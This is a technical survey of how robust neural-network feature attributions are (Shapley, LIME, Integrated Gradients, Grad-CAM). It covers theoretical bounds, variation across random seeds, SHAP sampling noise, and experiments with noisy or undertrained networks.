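Shapley values do well in the example because the waves are short and low, and removing a feature moves the input a long way across them. When a function bends little, the methods can't differ as much. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that any attribution that satisfies completeness, linearity and a further condition called sensitivity equals the gradient times the input, plus a remainder that depends on how strongly the function bends. In a nearly linear network, an error in the gradient therefore causes roughly the same error in all such methods.

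### A guarantee for removal-based attributions

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove that the resistance of Shapley values in the example is general. Take two models f and f′, one input x, and a removal-based method φ with d features. Then

‖φ(f, x) − φ(f′, x)‖₂ ≤ h · ‖f − f′‖.

The left side is the Euclidean distance between the two lists of scores. On the right, ‖f − f′‖ is the largest difference between the two models' outputs. The factor h is 2√d for occlusion, Shapley values and Banzhaf values, which are similar to Shapley values but give equal weight to all subsets of the other features. For RISE, h is √d, and for LIME it depends on the settings.

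The proof takes two steps. First, if the two models never differ by more than ε on the inputs with filled-in features, their average outputs on those inputs also differ by at most ε. Second, a Shapley value averages differences between two such average outputs. Each can be off by ε, so the score can be off by up to 2ε. If all d scores are off by 2ε, the error vector has length 2√d · ε. RISE averages outputs without subtracting them, so its factor is half as large.

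In the worked example, ε is 0.01 and d is 2, so the Shapley values can differ from the correct ones by at most 0.028. They actually differ by 0.007. The Integrated Gradients attributions differ from their correct values by 1.41, and the method has no bound of this form.

If f′ is the function the network was meant to learn, and the right attribution is itself defined by removal, the theorem bounds the network error. Lin and colleagues conclude that attributions should stay similar if engineers compress a network without changing its outputs much, and that a model closer to the ideal predictor should also have attributions closer to that predictor's.

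With many features, the guarantee may still be too weak to protect the ranking. Suppose we divide an image into 196 patches whose Shapley values add up to a change of 1 in the predicted probability. The average patch gets about 0.005. If the output error is at most 0.01, then by the theorem's reasoning each score could be off by up to 0.02, four times the average score. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case bounds are often far too pessimistic.

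They also compare the ways of combining outputs by a second measure, which uses the total size of the output differences over all subsets instead of the largest one. By that measure, the Banzhaf value is the most robust in its class. Their figures imply that the change in the vector of Banzhaf values has length at most 2ε, no matter how many features there are. However, Banzhaf values need not sum to the change in output. Among a class of methods whose scores do sum to it, the Shapley value is the most robust.

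### Realistic and unrealistic inputs

The guarantee depends on which set of inputs we search for the largest difference between the models, and that set depends on how the method removes features.

| What replaces the missing features | Inputs on which the models must agree |
|---|---|
| Fixed baseline values | All possible inputs |
| Marginal values (the interventional version described earlier) | All possible inputs |
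| Conditional values (the observational version) | Realistic inputs only |

For the first two options, good performance on test data doesn't establish that ε is small, because test accuracy is an average and ε is a maximum. Test data also contains only real inputs, whereas filling in features can produce unrealistic ones, such as a photograph with a grey square in it or a health record that combines a child's age with an adult's weight. Training doesn't correct the network's answers on such inputs, so those answers can be almost anything.

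*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) calls the resulting distortion missingness bias. Models misclassify inputs even when the relevant features are still there, because the blanked-out features push the input outside the training distribution. The paper concludes that LIME and SHAP scores computed from such outputs can't be trusted to show the model's reasoning. The scores arguably still record correctly how the network responds to blanks, but few people who ask for an explanation want to know that.

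Lin and colleagues make the dependence precise. Let Q be the probability that a filled-in input is realistic, ε the largest difference between the models on realistic inputs, and B a limit on the size of any output. Then the two models' outputs with missing features differ by at most

ε · Q + 2B · (1 − Q).

Suppose two classifiers output probabilities, so that B = 1, and differ by at most 0.01 on realistic inputs. The limit is 0.01 if every filled-in input is realistic, but 0.005 + 1 = 1.005 if only half of them are. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so a limit of 1.005 rules nothing out. Earlier work that Lin and colleagues cite exploited unrealistic inputs to hide models' reliance on a sensitive feature from LIME and SHAP.

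In theory, the conditional option closes the gap. Lin and colleagues assume exact conditional averages, but they note that estimating these in practice is more complex and error-prone. The option also makes attributions more sensitive to small changes in the input, because these changes alter the values that replace the missing features.

### Lin and colleagues' experiments

To test the theorem, the researchers set the coefficients of two four-feature logistic regression classifiers by hand. The first had coefficients (5, 0, 3, 1) and the second (0, 5, 3, 1), so they differed only in whether they used x₁ or x₂. These two features were identical in the data, so the classifiers gave the same output on every realistic input. Their Shapley values were almost the same with conditional removal but could differ widely with baseline or marginal removal. For example, at the input (1, 1, 0, 0) with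 a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values are (0.49, 0, 0, 0) for the first classifier and (0, 0.49, 0, 0) for the second.

When the researchers lowered the correlation between x₁ and x₂, the classifiers' predictions began to differ on real inputs too, and the advantage of conditional removal shrank. They found similar patterns for occlusion, Banzhaf values, RISE and LIME.

This stability has the same drawback as in the body mass index example. Conditional removal gives x₂ as much credit as x₁, even though the first classifier ignores x₂. Lin and colleagues suggest that it is perhaps reasonable for models with the same predictions on all realistic inputs to receive the same attributions. That may suit a scientist, but it does not suit an auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature.

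In a second experiment, the researchers made much larger changes. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the new attributions with the originals. They tested three image networks and a small network that rates wines from 11 chemical measurements. Once every layer of the wine network was random, the correlation fell to nearly zero for removal-based attributions but stayed around 0.5 for Integrated Gradients and for the gradient multiplied by the input. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the correlations for these last two methods fell only slightly.

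This result is compatible with the worked example, where the gradient methods were the fragile ones. The example concerns the worst case for a tiny change in the outputs, while this experiment makes a huge change and measures the typical effect. Both gradient methods multiply by the input or by its distance from the baseline, and that factor doesn't change with the weights, which probably explains part of the remaining correlation. The theorem doesn't predict the experiment's result, because it only sets an upper limit on how much attributions can change.

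The remaining experiments made small changes to the input instead of the network. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, made removal-based attributions steadier under these changes. Smaller weights also limit how sharply a network's output can bend, so by the earlier argument about K, weight decay might narrow the gap between output error and gradient error. These experiments did not measure that gap.

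### Curves of average effects

The same contrast between outputs and gradients appears in explanations of a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. In *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) study three curves that show a feature's average effect on the output. They prove limits on how far each curve can move when the model changes from f to f′.

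- Partial dependence sets the feature to a chosen value in every record, leaves the other features alone and averages the outputs. The curve can move by at most the largest difference between the outputs of f and f′ over all possible inputs.
- Conditional dependence averages the outputs over the values that the other features take when the feature has the chosen value. It can move by at most the largest output difference over realistic inputs.
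- Accumulated local effects average the slope of the output at each value of the feature, over the records that have that value, and add up these slopes from the low end of the range. The curve can move by at most the largest difference between the slopes of f and f′ over realistic inputs, multiplied by the distance from the low end.

The first two results follow directly from Lin and colleagues' proofs, and the third is new. In the worked example, suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal and range from 0 to 1. The partial dependence curve for x₁ is wrong by at most 0.01, and the conditional curve is exactly right because the sine term is zero when x₁ = x₂. But the slope with respect to x₁ is 2 wherever x₁ = x₂, so the accumulated effect at x₁ = 1 is 2 instead of 1, which is the largest error the bound allows.

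The way we estimate the curve can reduce this error. The older estimator divides the feature's range into bins and uses the difference in output across each bin instead of the derivative, which smooths the estimate when the bins are wide. With ten bins, each difference is off by at most 0.02, so the total is off by at most 0.2.

A constant error has the opposite effect. If the network's output is 0.5 too high everywhere, partial and conditional dependence are also 0.5 too high, but the slopes are exactly right.

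Baniecki and colleagues also tested the curves on pretrained three-layer networks for six tabular datasets, with tasks that included predicting income, diabetes and credit repayment. The datasets had 9 to 23 features each, and the networks' accuracies were between 74% and 92%. The researchers added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the weights, one layer after another from the output end, and measured how far each curve moved. They repeated this 20 times and averaged the results.

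In many cases the accumulated local effects, computed from derivatives, moved much less than the other two curves, even where the noise was strong enough to reduce the network's accuracy. The researchers count this as a failure because a curve that barely changes when the network gets worse is robust "in a bad way". The bounds don't rule this out, since they limit only the largest possible movement. One possible reason is that random changes to the weights shift all the outputs up or down together. Such a shift moves the partial and conditional curves, but it doesn't change the accumulated local effects unless someone adds the average prediction back in.

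## How much attributions change with the random seed

The bounds of Lin and colleagues limit how far an attribution can move when a network changes, but researchers have to measure how far it actually moves between two ordinary training runs. They train the same network many times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and compare the attributions for the same input. Woerl and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that for most methods, the part of the attribution that changes with the seed is larger than the part that stays the same.

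### The signal-to-noise ratio

The researchers trained 30 copies of ResNet18, a fairly small image network, on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Each copy started from different random weights. Accuracy on held-out images ranged from 87.4% to 89.1%, so it gives little reason to prefer one copy to another.

For one image, let μ be the average attribution over the networks and σ the standard deviation, both calculated separately for every pixel. The signal-to-noise ratio is

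SNR = ‖μ‖₂ / ‖σ‖₂,

where ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. Suppose an image had only two pixels and two networks gave them the scores (3, 1) and (1, −1). The average is (2, 0), the standard deviations are (1, 1), and the ratio is 2/√2, or about 1.4.

For the input gradient, the ratio of signal to noise averaged 0.589 over the validation images, so the noise was about 70% larger than the signal. This is the gradient of the class score before the network converts scores into probabilities, used because the gradient of a probability shrinks toward zero when the network is nearly certain.

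The ratio r also lets us estimate roughly how similar two networks' maps are. If each map is μ plus independent noise, their cosine similarity is about r²/(1 + r²), where 1 means the maps have the same proportions and about 0 means they are unrelated. The similarity is 0.26 for a ratio of 0.589, 0.5 for a ratio of 1, and 0.9 for a ratio of 3.

### Differences between methods

The table gives the ratios that Woerl and colleagues measured for ResNet18 on Imagenette and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The similarity and the number of networks follow from the Imagenette ratio.

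| Method | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 | Implied similarity of two maps | Networks to average for a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.386 | 0.365 | 0.13 | 61 |
| Input gradient | 0.589 | 0.555 | 0.26 | 26 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.650 | 0.628 | 0.30 | 22 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.681 | 0.789 | 0.32 | 20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.695 | 0.742 | 0.33 | 19 |
| LIME | 0.997 | 0.772 | 0.50 | 10 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.171 | 1.112 | 0.58 | 7 |
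| Grad-CAM, top layer | 2.363 | 1.593 | 0.85 | 2 |

DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back to the pixels. The researchers also tested two other architectures, VGG19 and the much deeper ResNet101. SHAP had the lowest ratio and top-layer Grad-CAM the highest for every combination of dataset and architecture.

Applying SmoothGrad on top of Integrated Gradients barely changed the ratio. SmoothGrad runs all its noisy copies of the input through the same network, so the effects of that network's seed remain.

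Grad-CAM's lead is partly an artefact of the ratio. Its scores are never negative, so they can't cancel out in the average. Even uniformly random scores between 0 and 1 would have a ratio of √3, or about 1.7. But the researchers also compared the maps for four images by structural similarity, which depends on the pattern, and got a similar ranking of methods, except that LIME did worse. So Grad-CAM probably is steadier, though its maps are very coarse and sometimes still differed enough between seeds to suggest different interpretations.

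### What the ratio depends on

Woerl and colleagues found no correlation between the quality of a prediction and its ratio, so a confident, correct answer doesn't indicate that the explanation would stay similar if the network were retrained. The average ratio did vary between the ten classes.

*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that for any two-class classifier and any unrelated, bounded and reasonably smooth function g, there is another classifier that gives the same answer on every input but has the gradient of g everywhere except close to the decision boundary. If g lies between −1 and 1, for example, the new classifier can output g + 2 where the original answers "yes" and g − 2 where it answers "no". The sign of the output then matches the original classifier's answer, and adding a constant doesn't change the gradient. The theorem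 only shows that such classifiers exist, but Black and colleagues also tested real networks on German Credit, a small dataset of loan applicants. Networks with similar accuracy shared on average fewer than two of their five most important features.

How much attributions change with the random seed depends a good deal on the architecture. Woerl and colleagues trained 20 networks for each of many simple architectures on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, and measured the ratio of the input gradient.

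- More filters per layer (from 4 up to 128) raised the ratio, roughly in proportion to the square root of their number. The researchers think a wide network averages over many internal paths.
- More layers (from one to four) lowered it.
- Nonlinear steps lowered it most. Adding either ReLU or max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, caused a sharp drop.

The linear designs with a convex training problem varied least. A convex problem has no separate local minima where different runs could end up, so the remaining noise may come from stopping training before it reached the minimum. Linear networks with more layers were noisier, and their training problem is not convex. Nonlinear networks may settle in different solutions, or they may amplify small numerical differences. The results fit both explanations, and the experiment can't separate them.

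Training details matter less, but they can't be ignored. Another 30 networks trained with a slower, more conventional procedure had a ratio of 0.79. The researchers call this similar to the original value and conclude that the fast procedure didn't cause the noise. That seems right, but the slower procedure would still reduce the number of networks needed for a ratio of 3 from 26 to 15.

The seed affects both the starting weights and the order of the training batches. To separate the two, the researchers trained networks that all started from the same weights. The signal-to-noise ratio was 0.830, compared with 0.694 when the starting weights varied too. When the starting weights are shared, their contribution is the same in every network, so it counts as signal instead of noise. If the total variance is 1 and the starting weights contribute v of it, then (0.694² + v)/(1 − v) = 0.830², which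 gives v ≈ 0.12. On this estimate, only about an eighth of the variance comes from the starting weights alone, so fixing them while the batches vary will still produce quite different maps. The estimate is crude because it relies on a single comparison and because the ratio for ResNet18 on Imagenette varied between the researchers' experiments.

### Averaging over an ensemble

Averaging the attributions of n independently trained networks leaves the signal μ unchanged and reduces the standard deviation from σ to σ/√n. The ratio of signal to standard deviation therefore grows by a factor of √n, which is about 5.5 for thirty networks and about 7 for fifty.

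To reach a ratio of 3, we need n = (3/r)² networks. For the input gradient this is (3/0.589)² ≈ 25.9, so 26 networks, and for SHAP it is (3/0.386)² ≈ 60.4, so 61. These numbers are slightly too low because an average over 30 networks still contains some noise, which is counted as signal in the formula. Even attributions of pure noise would have a ratio of about 1/√30, or 0.18. Correcting for this raises the requirement to about 30 networks for gradients and 80 for SHAP.

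Much smaller ensembles help on tabular data. Black and colleagues report that, on average, ensembling doubled the agreement between attributions on key measures. They also let an ensemble abstain when its members' votes are too close. With ten networks and a 5% significance level, for example, the ensemble makes a prediction if the vote is nine to one but abstains if it is eight to two. Abstaining increased agreement further where the individual networks varied a lot. The accompanying guarantee covers only the predictions, not the attributions.

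Training dozens of networks is expensive. NoiseGrad avoids the retraining, but its perturbed copies of one network all lie near a single solution.

Averaging attributions over seeds converges to their mean, which may not be the correct attribution, as the earlier example with the copied feature showed. Woerl and colleagues note that averaging doesn't remove the influence of the architecture or the training settings, or fix the known shortcomings of gradients as attributions.

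The average attribution may also match none of the networks. When several features carry the same information, each training run may rely on a different one, and the average spreads the attribution across all of them. A scientist may find this average useful, but an auditor needs the attribution for the network in use.

### Variation as a sign of accuracy

Woerl and colleagues warn against concluding from the table that SHAP is the worst method and Grad-CAM the best. They suggest that a method that picks out exactly the features a particular network uses might vary more with the seed, because it makes the influence of the starting weights more visible.

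In terms of the earlier formula, the spread of A(f) across seeds includes the spread of R(f), the right attributions of the different networks. If the networks use different features, a perfect method must return different maps. A method that ignored the network and traced the edges in the photograph would have no spread, so its ratio would be infinite.

The researchers didn't test their suggestion, and the ratio alone can't confirm it, because it doesn't distinguish a network's real peculiarities from a method's errors. In 2021 experiments by Zhou and colleagues, SHAP came closest to the known answer, placing more of its attribution inside the altered regions than the other methods did. This gives the suggestion some indirect support, since SHAP is the least reproducible method here, but the two groups used different images and networks.

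Another explanation for SHAP's low ratio is that SHAP and LIME usually rely on random sampling, so some of their spread could come from the explainer. The formula of Woerl and colleagues treats attribution methods as deterministic, so it counts all of the spread as variation from the network.

### Sampling noise in the explainer

To save time, most versions of SHAP fill in missing features from only a sample of the available records, called the background. They may also sample the combinations of features to remove. Two runs on the same network and the same input can therefore give different attributions.

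Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much of the disagreement comes from the model seed, which controls training, and how much from the explainer seed, which controls which background records SHAP draws. They varied one seed while holding the other fixed, ran each setting five times, and compared all ten pairs of runs for every test case. The models included decision trees, ordinary neural networks and a transformer for tabular data. The default background was 100 records.

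Retraining the model generally caused more disagreement than rerunning the explainer on the two small datasets, which had 392 and 988 records, but rerunning the explainer caused more on the two large ones, which had about 45,000 records each. This is probably because models differ less when they are trained on more data, while the explainer's sample of 100 records is no more representative when it comes from a larger dataset.

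The transformer predicted with 94% probability that one loan applicant was a bad risk. In one run of SHAP, the top three features behind that prediction were the credit amount, her existing credits and the loan's duration. In another run on the same transformer, they were her savings, her checking account and her credit history. This case is extreme, since the median applicant in that dataset had three features that stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs. Instability was common on the larger credit dataset, where the most important feature differed between two runs on the same transformer in 42.9% of comparisons.

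The scores themselves changed little. By Euclidean distance, almost no pair of explanations differed by more than the researchers' reference level for randomly allocated scores. When several features have nearly equal scores, a small change is enough to reorder them. Grouping five features as about equally important might have given a stable explanation even when a list of the top three changed.

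More computation reduces this kind of noise. For the same transformer and dataset, the top three features changed in 49% of comparisons with 100 background records and in 19% with 1,600. On the smallest dataset, using all the training records brought the disagreement to almost zero. On the 988-record dataset, 9% to 13% of comparisons still exceeded the threshold in most settings. This is probably because its 16 features allow 65,536 combinations and SHAP sampled at most 1,024 of them. The explainer seed did not reliably control the sampling of combinations, so the study does not fully separate its effect from that of sampling background records.

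Some ways of stabilising SHAP make its attributions more consistent without making them more accurate. Replacing the background with 100 cluster centres made repeated runs agree much better. But for a decision tree on the large credit dataset, the top three features differed from those computed with the full background in 89% of cases, compared with 6% for ordinary random samples. The cluster centres replace missing features with different values than the full background does, so SHAP consistently computes a slightly different quantity.

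For someone explaining a single deployed network, sampling noise is pure method error, and repeating the calculation removes it. Someone who wants to learn about the world has to deal with both sources. Let V_m be the variance between networks and V_e the variance that sampling adds. If we explain each of n networks m times and average everything, the variance is

V_m/n + V_e/(nm).

If both variances are 1, averaging ten explanations of one network gives a variance of 1.1, while averaging one explanation from each of ten networks gives 0.2. Running the explainer more times on the same networks cannot reduce the variance below V_m/n.

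### Which randomness matters, and how to report it

The most detailed comparison of training randomness so far is *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (September 2026). Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks that differed in only one way: the starting weights, the order of the batches, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. In another pool, everything varied. Within each pool, they kept the networks whose accuracy was close to the best, took pairs that gave the same answer for the same input, and measured how much their most important features overlapped.

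On three tabular datasets, varying the starting weights generally led to the lowest overlap, about as low as varying everything. Varying the batch order or dropout reduced overlap less. On two image datasets the differences were much smaller, which fits the modest effect of the starting weights in Woerl and colleagues' experiment. Apicella and colleagues can't tell whether the images or the architecture are responsible, because they used one kind of network for tables and another for images. They also suggest that accidental overlap is more likely on images, where the top 10% of a list contains about 300 values. But that can't explain a higher average, because two random rankings of any length share 10% of their top tenth on average.

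When the researchers kept only the image networks within 0.1 percentage points of the best accuracy, the networks' attributions agreed no better than with a 3-point cutoff. So selecting the most accurate networks doesn't remove the need to compare their explanations.

With very little data, the starting weights can decide almost everything. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) used input gradients to select the most important features in biological measurements of 13 coral samples. On an index where 0 means random selection and 1 means identical selections, changing only the seed gave 0.00 to 0.06. Keeping the seed and changing the training samples gave 0.13 to 0.30, so the selection depended more on the initial weights than on the corals. (A simple statistical test selected the same features every time, but it has no seed, so this doesn't show that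 they were the right ones.)

Coarser explanations seem to vary less with the seed. Afifi (2026), in *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, compared gradient attributions across four seeds of a network that plans delivery routes for 50 customers. The most important stop matched across seeds only about half the time, while the most important group of features, such as time windows or vehicle capacity, matched between 63% and 99% of the time. Part of this difference arises because agreement is easier with only four groups. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, ranked the regions of faces and medical scans by their attribution and combined the rankings over a whole test set. They found that the correlations between different models' rankings were stable across seeds. But their networks started from pretrained weights,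 which probably removed much of the variation.

Apicella and colleagues recommend that anyone who averages attributions also publish the spread, either as each feature's standard deviation across networks or as the share of networks that place it among their top features. Cases where good networks disagree strongly should be marked as uncertain and not given a single explanation. Hwang and colleagues likewise want SHAP users to report a distribution over repeated runs. In the copied-feature example, the attributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) would appear as an average of 0.5 for each feature with a standard deviation of 0.4, so a reader would know not to trust the even split. A large spread is a stronger reason to distrust an average than a small spread is to trust it, because networks trained on the same flawed data can all agree on the wrong feature.

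## Undertrained networks and noisy training data

Comparing networks trained with different seeds shows how much their attributions vary, but not whether the attributions become more accurate as the networks improve. To test this, researchers have trained networks on tasks where the correct attributions are known, varying the amount of data, the noise in it and the length of training. Networks that predicted better mostly had better attributions, but this trend is only a weak guarantee that any single network with good predictions also has good attributions.

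### How noisy data changes what a network learns

Noise in the labels and noise in the inputs affect attributions differently, which is easiest to see in a linear model. Suppose y = x₁ + 0.8x₂, where the two features are independent and each has a variance of 1. If we add random errors with a mean of zero to the recorded outcomes, the best weights are still 1 and 0.8. A model fitted to limited data misses these weights by a random amount and also gives a little weight to irrelevant features, but more data reduces both errors. With n training examples and label errors of standard deviation 1, the weight on an irrelevant feature is typically about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 examples and 0.01 for 10,000.

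Suppose we add errors of variance 1 to x₁ instead. Half the variation in the recorded x₁ then has nothing to do with the outcome, so its best weight falls to 0.5, below the weight of x₂. More data of the same kind doesn't correct this. In general, errors of variance τ² multiply the weight of an independent feature of variance σ² by σ²/(σ² + τ²). If all the features are equally noisy, their weights shrink by the same factor and their ranking doesn't change.

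### A few useful features among a hundred useless ones

The benchmark *ChaosMining* (2024) tests how well attributions find the relevant inputs when most are irrelevant. It uses 15 formulas, each with 1 to 10 features, to compute the outcomes, and adds 100 features of pure noise to the inputs. The researchers trained a standard network with three layers of 100 units for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), using data from a set of 10,000 examples with slight label noise. They then changed one setting at a time and repeated each experiment five times.

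Their measure, functional precision, is the fraction of the k top-ranked features that are in the formula, where k is the number of features the formula uses. For a formula with ten features, a random ranking of all 110 features would average 10/110, or about 0.09.

Predictions improved with more data, more layers, a higher learning rate and more dropout. They got worse with more irrelevant features, more label noise and wider layers. Precision rose and fell with prediction quality in most of these comparisons, though feature ablation (also called occlusion) was an exception when dropout changed. Precision also rose over the training epochs as the network improved, at a similar rate for all four methods tested.

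The result for width is surprising because a wider network can represent more. The researchers suspect that the extra units memorise the noise features. Woerl and colleagues found the reverse for reproducibility across seeds, which improved with width and worsened with depth. They used images and a different architecture, so the results don't conflict.

The plain input gradient usually had the highest precision, ahead of Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and feature ablation. Part of this lead probably arises because functional precision is based on which features appear in the true formula, while Integrated Gradients measures how much each feature contributed to the output for one input. Suppose a network has learned x₁ + x₂ + 0.05z, where z is irrelevant, and we explain the input x₁ = 0.02, x₂ = 0.5, z = 0.8. The gradient is (1, 1, 0.05), so its top two features are the right ones. Integrated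 Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives (0.02, 0.5, 0.04). It ranks z above x₁ because z added more to this output, and precision falls to one half.

When the researchers instead compared the scores with values computed from the true formula, the order reversed. Integrated Gradients came closest, followed by feature ablation and then the gradient. So the gradient found the relevant features well but estimated the size of their effects poorly.

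For images, the researchers placed a photograph 32 pixels wide on a background 224 pixels wide and trained eight architectures to classify the photograph. The background was either random noise or a picture of flowers, and the photograph was either centred or placed at a random position. Networks and attributions both did better with flowers than with noise, and better when the photograph was centred than when its position was random.

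To score a method, they drew the smallest rectangle around its highest-ranked pixels and computed the intersection over union with the true region. This measure is harsh. If one highlighted pixel is in a corner of the image and all the others are in the centred photograph, the rectangle grows to 128 by 128 pixels and the score drops from nearly 1 to 1/16.

The gradient again did best in general, but feature ablation beat it when the background was flowers and the position was fixed. The researchers think hiding whole patches suits backgrounds made of coherent objects. The grid may also have helped. Its 49 square patches are each 32 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, so a centred photograph fills the middle patch exactly. The grid can't be the whole explanation, because the photograph fits the patch just as well on a random-noise background, where the paper reports no such advantage for feature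 ablation.

*ChaosMining* also gives a practical reason to be cautious about the gradient. The researchers used attributions to discard the least important features of a bank's customer records, retraining the network after each round. Selecting features with feature ablation, Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT consistently led to better predictions than conventional feature selection, but selecting them with the plain gradient did not.

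### Noisy measurements in a simulated steel furnace

In *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling*, Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues (2024) added noise to the inputs instead of the labels. They simulated an electric arc furnace, which melts steel, and trained models to predict the steel's carbon content from variables such as arc power, oxygen flow and injected carbon. Because software could differentiate the simulation, they knew how sensitive the outcome really was to each controlled input. They trained the models on about 10,000 simulated batches with increasing noise in the input measurements, then explained the predictions on clean data.

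To compute their score, they multiply each attribution by the feature's value and rescale the results for each input to run from 0 to 1. They do the same to the true sensitivities, then subtract the mean squared difference between the two from 1. A perfect method scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.55.

The furnace results are for LightGBM, a model made of many decision trees. Neural networks were used only in a smaller test on a polynomial with two features. In both tests, explanations based on gradients got worse as noise made the predictions worse. But in the furnace test, a little noise in the training data improved the attributions. Kantz and colleagues suggest that the noise smoothed out erratic gradients, which is plausible for trees, whose output changes in steps.

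LIME and SHAP scored badly even without noise. The researchers attribute this partly to a score that favours methods measuring sensitivity. The scoring procedure also distorts SHAP's results. When features average zero, the correct SHAP value on a linear model is βx, but the procedure multiplies it by x again, giving βx², which has the wrong sign whenever x is negative. These results therefore provide little evidence of how noisy training data affects SHAP.

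On the polynomial, rescaling turns every pair of attributions into a 0 and a 1, so the score is the share of test inputs on which the method ranks the two features correctly. As a check, the researchers trained networks on random inputs. These networks still scored around 0.75 with gradient-type methods, though scores varied widely between runs. Evidently, a network can get a short ranking right fairly often without having learned the process.

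### Language models and messy text

The evidence about noisy text is less direct. In *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024) fine-tuned five small language models, including BERT and GPT-2, to classify short texts. At test time they added typing errors, swapped in synonyms or blanked out words. They measured each attribution's plausibility, which is how highly it ranked the words that human annotators had marked as important.

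As the researchers altered more of the text, accuracy and plausibility both fell. Blanking out words did the most damage, and realistic changes such as synonyms did the least. These results match the other experiments. But among individual texts that the models classified correctly, more uncertainty didn't always come with a less plausible explanation. With the altered texts included, the rank correlation between uncertainty and plausibility ranged from about 0 to −0.38 for film reviews. It was positive for two Twitter datasets, at 0.12 to 0.17 for sentiment and 0.10 to 0.45 for hate speech.

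Marjanović and colleagues suggest that training on messy text helps models find the important words even when their predictions are uncertain. They may be right, but they never varied the noise in the training data, and the datasets they compared also differ in size, task and annotation. On the Twitter sentiment data, the correlations were nearly the same for all five models, all four attribution methods and both measures of uncertainty, which suggests that the tweets themselves explain the result. For example, if annotators marked a larger share of the words in ambiguous tweets, even a random ranking of words would look more plausible on those tweets.

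### Networks stopped after one or two epochs

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to separate failures of the attribution method from faults in the network. They trained pairs of networks that differed only in training length, stopping one network in each pair after one or two epochs.

| Images | Accuracy, well trained | Accuracy, 1–2 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.1% | about 69% |
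| CIFAR-10 | 83.9% | 56.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 94.5% | 76.5% |

They first applied a common robustness score called sensitivity, which measures how far an image's attributions are from those of nearby training images that the network puts in the same class. A low score counts as good.

The score ranked the methods differently on the two networks. On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients was the least robust method for the well-trained network but the fourth most robust for the other. On the X-rays, guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, fell from third place to last.

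Two images can look alike to a person but not to the network, and this affects how attribution methods rank. Integrated Gradients attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline, so if two neighbouring images get class scores of 10 and 4, their attribution totals must differ by 6. The plain gradient has no such constraint. How much neighbours' outputs differ depends on training, so the same evaluation score penalises the methods to different degrees on different networks.

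Kiourti and colleagues propose output similarity-based robustness, a metric that compares an image only with others for which the network gives similar outputs. For each image, they train a second network, called a generator, to produce variations that have the same predicted class and a class score within a set distance of the original's. The metric is the average distance between the attributions for the original image and those for its variations. It ranked the attribution methods in the same order on the well-trained and badly trained networks.

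This is an improvement, but outputs counted as "similar" can still differ substantially. In the examples shown, class scores could differ by up to 5. If the predicted class's score rises by 5 and the others stay the same, its odds against each other class are multiplied by about 150. Both robustness scores are also plain distances, so a method that produces small attribution values will look more robust than one that produces large values unless the values are rescaled first. In the language experiments, which used a correlation and so ignored scale, Integrated Gradients was the most robust method for three of the five models.

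Neither score measures whether attributions are correct. A method that returned the same map for every image would get a perfect zero on both. The researchers' results also suggest that a robust method can be inaccurate. SmoothGrad came second for robustness but last for fidelity, which tests whether the scores of a group of features predict how much the output changes when a baseline replaces those features. However, this test favors Integrated Gradients, which estimates contributions relative to a baseline, over SmoothGrad, which doesn't when applied to plain gradients. The experiment therefore shows that changing the network alone can change a method's robustness score, but it doesn't establish whether an undertrained network's attributions are less accurate.

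### Following attributions from checkpoint to checkpoint

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) applies a stability score to training. One part of its Explanation Reliability Index computes a single input's attribution at successive checkpoints (saved copies of the network during training) or for different seeds, then takes the average distance Δ between neighbours in the sequence. Reliability is 1/(1 + Δ), so it is 1 when the attributions don't change and 0.5 when the average distance is 1.

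Sengupta and colleagues point out that a constant explanation again scores a perfect 1, and they call reliability necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. Even calling it necessary is too strong early in training, when the network is still learning which features matter and its attributions should change. Zhou and colleagues counted a method as failing when its maps did not reflect the network's growing reliance on a planted feature. Low drift is reasonable to require only late in training, when the network's function has nearly stopped changing.

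The published numbers also need careful reading. Across checkpoints, random attributions drifted less than Integrated Gradients on two of three datasets (0.60 against 0.68 for brain recordings, and 0.44 against 0.93 for electricity demand). One entry for SHAP is negative, which is impossible for an average distance. The index may still help detect that explanations have shifted after an update, but it seems a poor basis for choosing an attribution method.

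### How far accuracy predicts a correct attribution

*ChaosMining* gives the clearest evidence that accuracy and correct attribution go together, and its design helps explain why. Its features are independent, so a network that gives weight to an irrelevant one predicts less accurately. In a linear model with independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, true weights vᵢ and learned weights wᵢ, errors in the weights add exactly (w₁ − v₁)² + … + (w_d − v_d)² to the mean squared error. If they add only 0.01, any feature with a true weight above 0.15 must rank above every irrelevant one.

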